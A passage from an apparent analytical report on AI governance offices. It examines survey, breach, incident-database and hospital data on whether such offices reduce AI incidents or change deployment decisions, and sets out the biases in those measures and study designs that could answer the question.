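| Do incidents fall? | Yes, because the office looks for risks that no other unit owns | As much as with an office, if existing checks cover AI properly | Mainly where controls act after launch |
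| Does review before launch change decisions? | Yes, if reviewers are skilled, independent and able to insist | Yes, and existing reviewers can do it with the right training | Sometimes, but it misses faults that appear only in use |
| Do central gates cause delay and avoidance? | Not much, if only risky systems get a full review | Yes, if a gate repeats checks that staff already go through | Yes, and more so as teams change their systems more often |
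| Do lessons spread without a central unit? | Rarely, because nobody has the job of passing them on | Yes, through shared procedures, training and audits | Yes, if organisations assign people to review incidents and update the controls |

The answers may support different views. For example, central review could change many bad decisions but also lead some teams to hide what they are doing. The retailer would then have reason to keep the gate for systems that can seriously harm people and rely on built-in limits for the rest. If review rarely changed decisions, even a fast gate would waste the reviewers' time.

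## Do organisations with an AI governance office have fewer incidents?

The most direct way to answer this would be to count AI incidents in organisations before and after they set up an office, and over the same years in similar organisations that didn't. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or nearly does. None of the surveys, breach studies and incident analyses described below does this. The researchers mostly asked executives about policies, committees and monitoring tools, and few asked how many incidents took place.

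The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* comes closest to comparing companies by how they organise AI governance. Sentinella and colleagues write that companies usually begin by giving the work to existing staff and later hire and empower senior managers to lead it. They say their data suggest that having these managers leads to fewer "issues using AI". But they surveyed people only once, in spring 2024, so they can't tell whether the managers prevented problems or whether well-run companies were more likely to appoint them. An "issue" might also be a delay or a legal difficulty that harmed nobody.

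### What counts as an incident

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, show that official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes them. The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" cover only events that led to harm. If the homeware retailer's refund agent tried to pay out $120 and the payment system blocked it, the attempt could count under the database's definition but not under the OECD's. An office that encouraged staff to report near misses would then seem to increase incidents under the first definition and have no effect under the second.

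Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved when to count repeated failures as one incident and when to count them as many. When the refund agent paid 40 customers twice, the retailer could have recorded one incident or 40.

Company surveys use even looser definitions. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked about financial losses from AI-related risks. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) describes a survey by the security company DigiCert, which counted vulnerabilities that a firm had identified, even if nothing more had happened. *Control* (2026), from Box, which sells document storage with AI features, covers AI tools that showed users content they should not have been able to see. *The governance gap*, from the investment firm Georgian, asked about several kinds of incident separately. IBM (2026) studied only organisations that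 had suffered a data breach, and asked whether any breach had targeted their AI.

| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Any financial loss from an AI-related risk | 99% |
| DigiCert, in eWeek | An AI-related incident or an identified vulnerability | 78% |
| Box | An AI tool showed a user content that the user had no right to see | 49% |
| Georgian | A model's false output caused a business error in the past 12 months | 40% |
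| IBM | A breach that targeted AI models or applications, among breached firms | Just over 20% |

Differing definitions explain only some of the gaps between surveys. Box's 49% and Georgian's 17% for data leakage describe much the same kind of event, but Georgian asked technical decision makers about the past year, while Box appears to have set no time limit. A researcher who took the incident rate for firms with an office from one survey and the rate for firms without one from another could therefore find that firms with an office have more incidents or fewer, depending on the surveys chosen.

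### What EY's executives reported

EY's Responsible AI Pulse survey is one of the few in which the same people answered questions about both governance and harm. In the summer of 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries. All worked for companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and had some responsibility for AI. The press release gives conflicting dates and conflicting counts of the executives' roles, but this makes little difference to the findings.

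EY asked about ten measures for communicating principles, putting them into practice and overseeing them. The average company had adopted seven. The oversight measures include an internal or external committee that checks whether the company follows its principles. EY did not ask whether this committee had permanent staff, so the survey covers something closer to an algorithm review board than to an AI governance office.

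EY says that companies with oversight committees or real-time monitoring are far more likely to report improvements in revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. Its press release quantifies this only for monitoring. Companies with it were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. These percentages compare how many companies reported an improvement, not how large it was. Across the whole sample, 54% reported an improvement in revenue growth and 48% in cost savings. If 70% of the companies had real-time monitoring, which is about the average for the ten measures, the figures would be roughly as follows.

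| | With monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Report better revenue growth | 58% | 44% |
| Report better cost savings | 54% | 33% |

A company whose revenue rose by 0.1% because of AI counts the same here as one whose revenue rose by 10%. Neither row concerns incidents. Engineers in a product team can also monitor a system without a governance office.

EY's best-known figure on harm is that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* also says that companies with monitoring and committees see "far fewer risks", but the 30% figure refers to defined principles, not committees. The figure also seems to count kinds of risk rather than events. If so, a company whose hiring model was biased once would score the same as one whose model was biased for a year.

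The list of risks is also broad. The most common were breaches of AI regulations (57%), harm to the company's sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A reviewer who made the refund agent fairer to customers would have done little for the sustainability goals. Since 99% of the companies reported some financial loss, only about ten of the 975 had none, far too few to compare with the rest.

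EY found that companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had, on average, 4.5 out of 10 of the controls it considers correct, while companies that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. A big loss normally gives a company a reason to add controls, which would weaken this pattern, so the link is harder to dismiss than most. But EY didn't adjust for company size. A very large company probably runs more AI, has more to lose and takes longer to install a control everywhere. An executive who remembers a $10 million loss may also judge the company's controls more harshly.

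EY's test of its respondents raises doubts about all these answers. It asked them to match suitable controls to five AI risks, and only 12% got all five right. The share was 11% among chief risk officers, 15% among chief AI officers and chief digital officers, and about a quarter among chief information and technology officers. Many of the people who told EY which controls their company had may therefore not have known which ones it needed. EY also sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if executives conclude that governance is worthwhile.

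### What IBM's breach data can and can't show

IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches is probably the most quoted source on this question. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the 2026 study. IBM, which sells security products of the kind the results favour, paid for the study, analysed the data and published the results. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), the study drew on 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions and covered 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026.

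Of these organisations, 68% had no AI governance policy in place, made up of 35% with no policy and 33% still writing one. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) wrongly reports that 68% had no policy "at all". The 2025 figure was 63%, made up of 41% with no policy and 22% still writing one. The share of organisations with no policy has therefore fallen, but so has the share with a finished one.

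We can't tell from the 68% figure whether a policy prevents breaches, because every organisation in the sample had been breached. To find out, a researcher also needs the share without a policy among similar organisations that were not breached. Suppose there were 6,020 of these, ten for each breached organisation. About 409 of the breached organisations lacked a finished policy and 193 had one, so the breach rates with and without a policy would depend only on how many of the 6,020 had a finished policy.

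| Unbreached organisations without a finished policy (invented) | Breach rate without a policy | Breach rate with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 6% |
| 68% | 9% | 9% |
| 80% | 8% | 14% |

IBM's 68% is consistent with all three rows, even though a policy appears to halve the risk in the top row and raise it by three-quarters in the bottom row.

Other surveys don't provide a sound comparison for the 32% figure among breached organisations, because the three surveys asked different people about different kinds of policy. In the 2026 survey of security chiefs by IANS and Artico Search, 66% had a dedicated AI policy, which makes the breached organisations look badly governed. But Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) reports that only 26% of organisations had comprehensive AI security policies, which makes the breached organisations look slightly better than average.

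IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) said that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". But all 600 organisations in the study had suffered breaches (IBM, 2025), so it cannot compare them with organisations that had not.

One can still compare organisations whose AI was attacked with those breached in some other way. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, which are rules about who or what may use the AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported having such controls. ComplexDiscovery puts the share with an AI-related incident at 21%, or about 126 organisations. Roughly 116 of these lacked the controls and 10 had them, compared with about 361 and 241 in the full sample. AI incidents therefore occurred in about 32% of the organisations without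 access controls and 4% of those with them.

That is a large difference, but it comes from two questions that may have been worded differently. People whose AI has just been breached are also likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". Even if the link is real, a security team can install access controls without a governance office. An office might help by making those controls a condition of approval, as the retailer's office did with the refund agent's limits.

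Between IBM's 2025 and 2026 figures, the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%, and the share that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. The share with an AI-related incident rose from 13% to 21%. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes the approval as coming from IT. These changes don't establish that weaker controls led to more incidents, because Ponemon studies different organisations each year, and companies used much more AI in the second year, which could explain the rise even if controls had stayed the same. ComplexDiscovery also notes that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes and that Ponemon did not test whether those who declined to take part were different.

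The data are better suited to studying the cost of breaches than their frequency, because researchers can compare costs among breached organisations. Breaches involving unapproved AI use cost $5.39 million on average, about 8% more than the overall average of $4.99 million. Breaches at organisations with poor visibility of which applications staff use cost about $201,000 more than average. A governance office that keeps a good AI inventory might reduce those costs. However, Ponemon estimated costs from interviews, not accounts, and looked at each factor in isolation. Organisations that know what software they run probably do many other things well, which could also lower their costs.

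### The claim of 45% fewer incidents

The website Shadow AI Watch (2026) says firms that formally oversee AI report 45% fewer security incidents involving AI and take 70 days less to deal with a breach. It credits *AI Security Statistics 2026* (Kumar, 2026), a compilation published in March 2026 by Practical DevSecOps, a company that sells security training. Shadow AI Watch says the compilation draws on IBM, Gartner, the FBI and others, but it doesn't name the study behind the 45%, the number of organisations in it or its definition of an incident. Without these details, the figure isn't evidence and can't justify an office.

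Shadow AI Watch may have misinterpreted the 70 days. IBM's 2026 report has a similar gap, 215 days against 280, between organisations that use AI and automation heavily in their own security work and those that use none. That comparison is about defending networks with AI rather than governing AI.

Similar figures appear in advertising. Gartner's *Identifying “Unknown Unknowns”*, which promotes the research firm's advisory services, lists "40% fewer AI ethics incidents" and an eightfold "performance advantage" among the benefits of good governance. Gartner's surveys are more careful but don't measure incidents. In its *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025), a survey of 360 people, organisations that regularly audited their AI were over three times more likely than the rest to get high value from generative AI, but they could still have had many incidents.

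### An analysis of 480 public incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database instead of surveys. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 by limiting them to 2020–2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with governance after launch. They used software to search the reports on each incident for signs that the organisation had met rules in the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and EU data protection law.

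Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Mumtaz and colleagues judged 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) at least partly compliant with the AI Act's rule that systems be monitored after launch, against 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They say internal monitoring is plausibly "a direct contributor" to compliance and suggest that organisations start there.

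Much of this gap comes from the scoring. To decide whether an organisation met the monitoring rule, Mumtaz and colleagues looked for words about monitoring and at how the incident came to light. If internal monitoring had detected the incident, that already counted as evidence that the organisation met the rule. Their statistical test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't correct for this overlap.

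The gap also appears under NIST's framework, where 95.8% of the internally detected incidents scored well, compared with 58.1% of the others. This gap is much smaller than the one under the AI Act, and the NIST score also includes an item on monitoring. The analysis found evidence of that item in 45 of the 480 incidents (9.4%), the same number as were judged compliant under the AI Act (21 plus 24). The two scores probably share much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds little.

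The label "non-compliant" can also mislead, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply to any of these organisations. A news report may omit monitoring because it didn't interest the journalist. Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of a data protection assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, a figure that reflects what reporters write down at least as much as what companies do. They acknowledge some of these limits, noting that 24 cases are few, that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that organisations found and fixed without publicising them. They call for a study that matches similar organisations.

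Public databases can mislead anyone trying to judge AI governance offices. If an office finds a fault early and corrects it, the incident may never become public, so the database may leave out the cases in which the office worked. Companies' internal records also differ sharply from public ones in who finds incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors presumably caught the rest. In the public database, internal monitoring found 5% of incidents.

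Even with perfect scoring, the analysis couldn't show whether monitoring prevents incidents, because it covers only systems that had an incident. IBM's sample has the same weakness.

### Why a good office can look worse

An office affects both how many incidents an organisation has and how many it detects. Suppose a firm with an office has 60 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a similar firm without one has 100 and detects 30%. The firm with the office would record 48 incidents and the other firm 30, even though the firm with the office had fewer.

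| | With an office | Without an office |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 60 | 100 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Incidents on record | 48 | 30 |
| Incidents nobody noticed | 12 | 70 |

If an AI governance office cuts a firm's incidents by 40% but raises the share detected from 30% to 80%, the firm records 60% more incidents. The office would have to prevent more than 62.5% of incidents before the recorded number fell. An executive who looked only at the records might close the office after its first year.

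The bias can also make a governance office appear to prevent incidents when it doesn't. If staff reported half as often to avoid a forty-hour review, detection would fall from 30% to 15%, and the firm would record 15 incidents instead of 30.

Box's survey shows a pattern similar to the one in the table. Among the organisations Box considers most advanced in their use of AI, 60% reported that an AI tool had exposed data to the wrong user, compared with 46% of those at an early stage. But 73% of the advanced organisations said they had comprehensive visibility of how staff use AI tools with company content, compared with 17% of the early ones. Among the early organisations, 28% either knew of no incident or had never checked.

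Excluding that 28%, 46 of the remaining 72 in every hundred early organisations had an incident, or 64%. That is slightly more than the 60% among the advanced ones, some of which presumably also never checked. Differences in detection could therefore explain the whole gap between 46% and 60%. They could hardly explain why advanced organisations were nearly twice as likely to report a *significant* incident (32% against 17%), because a serious exposure of data is harder to overlook. Box's explanation is that advanced organisations run more AI agents connected to more of their data, so more can go wrong.

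Box concludes that maturity makes incidents visible but doesn't eliminate them, and compares this with aviation, where the safest fleets keep the densest incident logs. This may be right, but the figures would look the same if advanced organisations had simply taken more risks than their controls could handle. Box sells tools for controlling what AI can see, and either explanation is likely to make readers want them. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *The governance gap* describes the same pattern in a survey of 687 IT and security leaders by Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices. AI risk rose as organisations matured. Neither company asked whether an organisation had an AI governance office.

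Organisations with a governance office may also use more AI, which can hide the office's effect on incidents even if every incident is detected. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI governance were early adopters of AI agents, against 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing theirs. Google paid for the survey of 300 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Suppose a firm with an office runs 200 AI systems and has 60 incidents, while a firm without one runs 50 and has 25. The first firm has more than twice as many incidents but fewer per system (0.3 against 0.5).

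Incidents may also lead organisations to open governance offices, because many improve governance after something has gone wrong. IBM says that more than half of the breached organisations in its 2026 study planned to invest in AI security and governance tools afterwards, up 88% on the year before. If firms tend to open offices after bad incidents, a survey will find offices mostly in firms with a bad history and may wrongly suggest that offices increase incidents.

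Following one firm over time doesn't solve this, because a very bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. If a thousand firms each average ten incidents a year, about 14 of them will have 18 or more in a given year by chance alone. If those 14 firms all open an office in response, they will average about ten incidents the next year, a fall of at least 44%, even if the office has no effect.

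Another bias makes offices look more effective, because companies with careful managers and money to spare are more likely to create one and would probably have had fewer incidents even without it. Some of these biases favour offices and others count against them, and nobody has measured their size. A survey that found fewer or more incidents in firms with offices would therefore reveal little about whether the offices reduce incidents.

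### Studies that could answer the question

A staggered roll-out would deal with several of these problems. Suppose a company brings its 12 subsidiaries under a central AI governance office, three each quarter, in random order. Researchers then compare the subsidiaries that have joined with those still waiting. Because the order is random, subsidiaries with a bad history are no more likely to join early. A new model from a common supplier would affect both groups. The company would have to install the same monitoring in all 12 before any of them joins, so that detection doesn't change when the office arrives. The waiting subsidiaries might copy the office's methods, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

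The main obstacle to answering this question is the small number of incidents. By a common approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall requires about 77 incidents in the comparison group, with about 46 expected in the other. A company with 20 incidents a year, split evenly between the two groups, would need nearly eight years to reach 77 in the comparison group. Several companies would therefore have to take part and use the same definition of an incident. A government could also run such a study. US federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI systems, so researchers would know how many systems each agency runs, but would still need comparable records of incidents.

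*Comparing systems near a threshold.* Many offices fully review only systems that reach a certain risk score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 20 and full review starts at 12. Systems that score 11 and systems that score 12 are probably similar, so if the 12s have fewer incidents, full review is a likely reason. This method doesn't require choosing systems for review at random, and an office with enough systems could try it with its existing records. It would need a finer score than the retailer's, which sets the tier by the highest of five marks.

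Teams can spoil this comparison by adjusting their answers to stay below the score that triggers full review. Researchers can check for this by counting the systems on each side of that threshold. If 60 systems scored 11 and only 25 scored 12, some teams probably adjusted their answers. The method also measures only the effect of full review on borderline systems, which aren't the ones that most need it, and not the effect of the office's other work.

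Random audits of systems in use would avoid relying on organisations' own reports. Independent testers would pick AI systems at random from organisations with and without offices and run the same tests on each. For the refund agent, they might check its error rates for different groups of customers and try to make it exceed its limits. If 20% of systems had a serious fault in organisations without an office and 12% did in organisations with one, the testers would need about 325 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An organisation without an office may have a poor AI inventory, so the testers would also have to search purchasing records and network traffic for unregistered systems.

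The last requirement affects any study that uses incidents per system in use, which is otherwise a sensible measure. If the two firms with 60 and 100 incidents each run 100 systems, their true rates are 0.6 and 1.0 incidents per system. Suppose the first firm, which has an office, lists 95 of its systems and the second lists 50. The first then records 48 incidents over 95 systems, about 0.5 each, and the second records 30 over 50, or 0.6 each. The second firm's poor inventory raises its recorded rate, while its poor detection lowers it. The two errors partly cancel here, but they might not for another pair of firms.

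Researchers can estimate how many incidents went undetected if they have two independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose monitoring at the retailer finds 40 wrong refusals in a month, customer complaints reveal 30, and 24 appear in both lists. Monitoring caught 24 of the 30 in the complaints, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all wrong refusals, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so both missed about four. The method fails if the two sources tend to miss the same cases, for example because the agent's logs are incomplete for customers who write hesitant English and those customers also seldom complain.

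Outcomes that outsiders record, such as complaints to a regulator, lawsuits and insurance claims, would also help. An office can't raise these numbers just by looking harder for incidents, but they cover only the harms that people notice and pursue.

The cheapest improvement would be for Ponemon to put its governance questions to organisations that were not breached, matched by industry, country and size to the 602 that were. It would also need to ask whether each organisation has an AI governance office, and when it opened. Researchers could then compare how common these offices are in the two groups, and by leaving out offices that opened after the breach they could remove one of the ways in which incidents lead to offices. The answers would still be self-reported, and careful companies would still be more likely to have an office.

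## Does review before deployment change decisions?

An AI governance office that can't show fewer incidents might still show that its reviews change what the organisation does. Reviews are much more common than incidents, and each ends in a decision that can be recorded. A pre-deployment review can lead to a refusal, approval with conditions, a redesign or the team withdrawing its request. If the executive approves the system as proposed, the review hasn't changed the outcome, although it may have given the executive better reasons for the decision.

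Counts of these outcomes can overstate or understate the effect of review. Suppose the homeware retailer's office attaches conditions to 60 requests in a year, but 50 of the teams had already planned to do what the conditions require. The reviews then changed ten decisions. But a team that expects a refusal may drop its plan without filing a request, and the office never learns that it influenced the decision. An office could measure part of its effect by comparing each team's first launch plan with what went live. Published counts rarely include this comparison.

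### Eight review boards in 2023

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is the first detailed account of review boards in practice. The three researchers, from the US research institute RTI International, contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. They looked for people who work with AI, because leaders and marketing staff might know the policy without having seen it applied. Eight of the 17 described a board that reviewed algorithms or AI systems at their organisation.

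| Board | What it reviews | Power to decide | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems selected by risk | None | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | None | Still to be decided |
| Health A | Everything | Majority vote | Number of approvals, and of issues caught before deployment |
| Health B | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Still to be decided |
| Health C | Everything | The co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews held and their outcomes |
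| Health D | What developers ask it to review | None | Not specified |
| Finance A | Everything, in more depth if the risk is higher | Consensus | Overdue findings that still need fixing |
| Finance B | Everything, in more depth if the risk is higher | Consensus | No public failures |

Three of the eight boards had no power to decide, and four, including those three, had no settled measure of success. Chance alone would produce that overlap about one time in 14, so with so few boards it is only a hint. A plausible reason for the overlap is that a board that only gives advice makes no decisions to count.

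Few of the measures would show whether the reviews changed anything. Two that would are Health A's count of issues caught before deployment and Health C's record of outcomes. Finance A's overdue findings show that its reviewers ask for corrections and that some teams are slow to make them. A count of approvals would rise just as fast if the board approved everything. Finance B could go years without a public failure either because its reviews are good or because it is lucky.

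Hadley and colleagues report what the boards measure but not the results, so we don't know how many systems any of them changed or refused. Nobody they interviewed could name a threshold for success. Two interviewees, from health and finance, wanted to count the mistakes reviewers caught but so far had only anecdotes. Some boards review a system at several stages of development, so they can approve it on conditions or comment while the developers can still change it. This suggests that reviews lead to redesigns, but the evidence is the interviewees' description of the process, not a record of what happened.

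The paper concludes that review boards are among the more impactful ways to govern AI inside an organisation. This conclusion is based on practitioners' opinions, including those of nine people who had no board to observe, seven of whom thought one would be promising. The most common worry, raised by 13 of the 17 practitioners, was the tension between responsible AI and profit. Six said responsibility was hard to enforce, particularly where the board could not stop a system.

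An advisory board can influence a company that chooses to listen. In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took its AI ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members of the board resigned, and the company paused the project. The public reaction probably did more than the board's vote to bring about the pause.

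### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals provide much better numbers, because a large national survey asks them whether they test predictive AI on their own patients. This software estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or to return to hospital after discharge. Local testing matters because the software can perform much worse in a new place. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used sepsis model scored 0.63 in the University of Michigan's outside test. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. A hospital that obtained this result before launch would have a good reason to refuse the model or change how staff use it.

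Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota, where some of the researchers work. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that 61% of the hospitals using the models tested their accuracy locally and 44% tested them for bias. Bielick and colleagues repeat the percentages but mistakenly treat all 2,425 hospitals as users of the models.

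ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, has published comparable figures for 2024 on hospitals whose predictive AI is built into their electronic health record software.

| Hospitals that did this for all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored the models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

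*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, another analysis of the survey, gives almost the same rates. The rise of 13 percentage points in bias testing is large for one year, but only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, and a different set may have replied the year before. ONC weighted the answers to correct for this, but only for differences in size, ownership and similar characteristics. In 2024, 21% said they didn't know whether their hospital tested for bias.

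Hospitals tend to do either all of these checks or none. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers and also included hospitals that run predictive models outside the health record. It found that 47% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models and 33% carried out none. The remaining fifth did one or two.

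These data are better than those from company surveys because the researchers have no governance product to sell and the questions concern specific activities. However, the person answering is usually the hospital's chief information officer, who may also be responsible for the models. The data also cover testing but not the decisions that followed, so a hospital that found a serious bias and kept using the model unchanged would count the same as one that withdrew it.

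### Do hospitals with a committee test more?

ONC found that 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. In 74% of hospitals, more than one person or group was accountable; 60% named department heads and 55% named a designated senior executive.

ONC doesn't break down testing rates by whether a hospital has a committee. But if 66% of hospitals have a committee and only 57% test most models for bias, at least 9% have a committee and don't test most models for bias. That is about one in seven of the hospitals with a committee. The figures don't show whether hospitals with a committee are more likely to test. Every hospital that tests might have a committee, in which case 86% of hospitals with a committee would test and none of the others would. Both groups might equally test at the same rate of 57%. It is even possible, though it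 seems unlikely, that every hospital without a committee tests and only about a third of those with one do.

ONC could use the survey answers it already holds to check whether hospitals with a committee are more likely to test models locally. However, Fierce Healthcare reports that local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own models. These hospitals can probably also afford a committee, so any difference in testing could be due to money rather than the committee.

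Interviews with hospital staff are consistent with this. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study that interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. Some centres had explicit and thorough procedures for governing predictive models. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study classed the others as "emerging" or "interpersonal", and that each centre's resources shaped its approach. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024), drawing on its own interviews, judged that hospitals' governance structures can vary a good deal and still be effective. That would favour choosing a structure to suit the resources available, but effectiveness here was judged by people involved in governance, not measured.

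Review is particularly weak for purchased models. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their health record supplier. Hussein and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for governing AI in healthcare and found that they gave less attention to evaluating outside products than to most other topics. Committees may therefore have the least guidance for the tools they see most often. The Advisory Board (2025) reports a 2025 survey by the market research firm Black Book in which 80% of 182 hospital leaders said suppliers' claims about AI were hard to verify without formal governance.

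The survey also found that 70% of the leaders had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak goals, a poor fit with staff's work or gaps in the data. A failed pilot changes a decision only after the hospital has spent money and perhaps exposed patients to the tool. A good review should find some of these problems before launch, because a reviewer can ask which data the tool needs and whether the hospital has them. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety. Large health systems planned 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%.

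### Hospitals that test thoroughly adopt later

Everson and colleagues provide the closest thing to national evidence that careful review affects a decision. They compared hospitals that already used generative AI in the health record in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Among these hospitals, half of those that did all three checks on their predictive models had already started, compared with 78% of those that did one check.

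Part of that gap has other causes, such as which company supplies the health record. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have already started than hospitals with one. They suggest that hospitals with all three checks are more cautious and want better evidence before adopting.

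Hospitals that did no checks were also less likely to have started using generative AI than those that did one, so more review doesn't simply mean later adoption. Some hospitals may wait because they are careful and others because they lack the staff or money to begin. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that testing caused the delay. The checks were also on predictive models, not the generative AI that hospitals were deciding whether to adopt.

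Delaying a tool for a year is also different from refusing it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals used generative AI in the health record in 2025, compared with 56% that used it or planned to within a year in 2024. Hospitals on the whole therefore appear to have gone ahead with their plans. Counting tools outside the record, 77% used generative AI. Hospitals with any AI use reported an average of nine uses from a list of 16, which gives their committees many more decisions to make. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, still reports significant gaps in validation and in measuring success, as Hadley and colleagues did in 2023.

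### Counts from two hospital programmes

A single programme can track what happened to each request, so it can report what surveys don't. Hussein and colleagues describe the oversight of algorithms at Duke University's health system, where a model must pass checkpoints during its development and use. A model can be stopped at each checkpoint, much as it can at the gates of an AI governance office. Duke had 52 models under this oversight when its researchers published the framework, which is a reasonable scale. A count of the models that failed a checkpoint, or passed only after changes, would be much more useful for judging whether review changes decisions.

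Stanford Health Care has published outcomes, though for very few systems. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes its assessments of six AI tools that the hospital was considering, two of which moved on to planning and implementation. The assessors looked for ethical conflicts, projected costs and used simulations to estimate how useful each tool would be given the staff available to act on its output. Staff capacity can matter more than accuracy. If a tool flags 50 patients a day and nurses can visit ten, the hospital gets no benefit from the other 40 flags, however accurate they are.

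Only two of the six tools moved forward, which suggests that the review does more than approve whatever it receives. But the other four may have stalled because of money or competing projects, and some may have gone ahead later. Stanford also has an unusually strong data science team, so a community hospital using the same form with a part-time committee might reach different conclusions.

### US federal agencies under compulsory review

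US federal agencies are a test case for AI governance imposed by an outside body. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set an April 2026 deadline for its minimum practices, which forced agencies to decide what to do about high-impact systems they were already running.

Some of those decisions changed which systems agencies used. The Department of Veterans Affairs either retired or returned to pre-deployment four high-impact systems, about 4% of its total. That figure doesn't include systems the department improved in order to keep them, which may be the more common result of a deadline.

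In the cases where FedScoop gave specific numbers, agencies excused just as many systems from some or all of the requirements, three by reclassifying them and one by waiver. The numbers are too small and incomplete to give a rate, but they illustrate a problem with judging compliance from the inventories alone. Withdrawing a dangerous system and reclassifying it both reduce the number of high-impact systems by one.

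An agency's own statement of compliance is weak evidence too, as with NASA's assurance about a system whose independent review was unfinished. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), an earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses of AI. The audit predates the current rules and so does not measure compliance with them, but its findings are a reason to check the newer inventories independently.

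The federal record suggests that it is easier to require agencies to set up governance structures than to get them to make decisions. An agency can appoint an officer and convene a board within weeks, but deciding that a system shouldn't run requires somebody to test it and somebody senior to accept losing it. A fixed deadline for withdrawing systems that fail the requirements probably makes that loss easier to accept, because the agency then has to document a reason for keeping one.

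### Reviews at technology companies

Companies publish more about how many reviews they hold than about the outcomes. Microsoft, for example, reported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses in a year, but that total would be the same whether reviewers required substantial changes in a tenth of the cases or in half of them.

*Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Crampton, 2022) reports that the company decided to retire tools that claimed to infer people's emotional states from their faces, partly because experts do not agree on what "emotions" are. It also reports that a review of a service that creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice led Microsoft to restrict which customers could use it and to add technical measures to help ensure that the speaker takes part. Crampton, then Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, chose the examples, so they show that the process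 can lead to withdrawal or conditional approval, but not how often it does.

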